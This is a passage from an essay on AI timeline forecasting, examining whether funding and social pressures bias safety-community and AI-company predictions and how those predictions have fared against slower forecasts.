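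The author, a self-described outsider with no job or grant to lose, gave no examples of researchers who had hidden such a belief. Readers gave the essay a score of −5. They could have been penalising its despair, but they could equally have objected that it treats extinction as proven and explains disagreement by other people's incentives. The point about funding is reasonable, since safety organisations depend on donors who think the problem can be solved. But the essay lists short timelines among the things people may freely say, so any taboo here is on hopelessness rather than on predicting a particular date.

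### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody seems to have measured these pressures properly. Researchers could ask the same question of people with similar training and experience in AI companies, safety organisations and universities, then ask again after some had changed jobs. Funders could also check whether applicants with long timelines got fewer grants than equally qualified applicants with short ones. Without such figures, the best available evidence is how these groups revise their forecasts and how accurate those forecasts have been.

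Many people in these groups lengthened their timelines in 2025, which should have been hard if they were under strong pressure to keep them short. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both moved to later dates and kept their readers, so members can evidently move in the unfashionable direction without losing their standing. Wiblin recorded a video explaining why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but opinion had started to swing back before he could publish it. When a large group changes its mind twice in about a year, some people are probably following others, even if good evidence prompted each change.

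The forecasts have been somewhat too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In the autumn he said this was now true at Anthropic and some other companies. When the interviewer pressed him, he explained that he meant many teams rather than all of them, a qualification that the post about the bubble criticized. His forecast was wrong about code in general, and he should have said so. The house-party timeline also looks too early. If it was one to two years from October 2025, the first year has passed without AI that can do all of people's intellectual work.

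These errors are much smaller than those of people who expected slower progress. Benjamin Todd scored the forecasts and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while the researchers surveyed in 2016 were decades too late on mathematics. Someone who held the typical view at an AI company or on a safety forum in 2022 would have been less surprised by the next four years than someone who held the typical view among AI researchers as a whole.

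That is a good reason to take these groups' forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show that their members formed them well. In the example of the ten colleagues, if AGI arrives after 11 years, the group's average of 12 will look excellent, even though eight of the ten only copied the right person. People who defer to the same few forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, so four years of good forecasts may amount to only a few independent successes. Nearly all of those successes concern what AI can do in coding, mathematics and tests. As for when human-level AI will arrive, Karpathy's forecast of ten years and the one or two years he heard at parties could each still turn out to be right.
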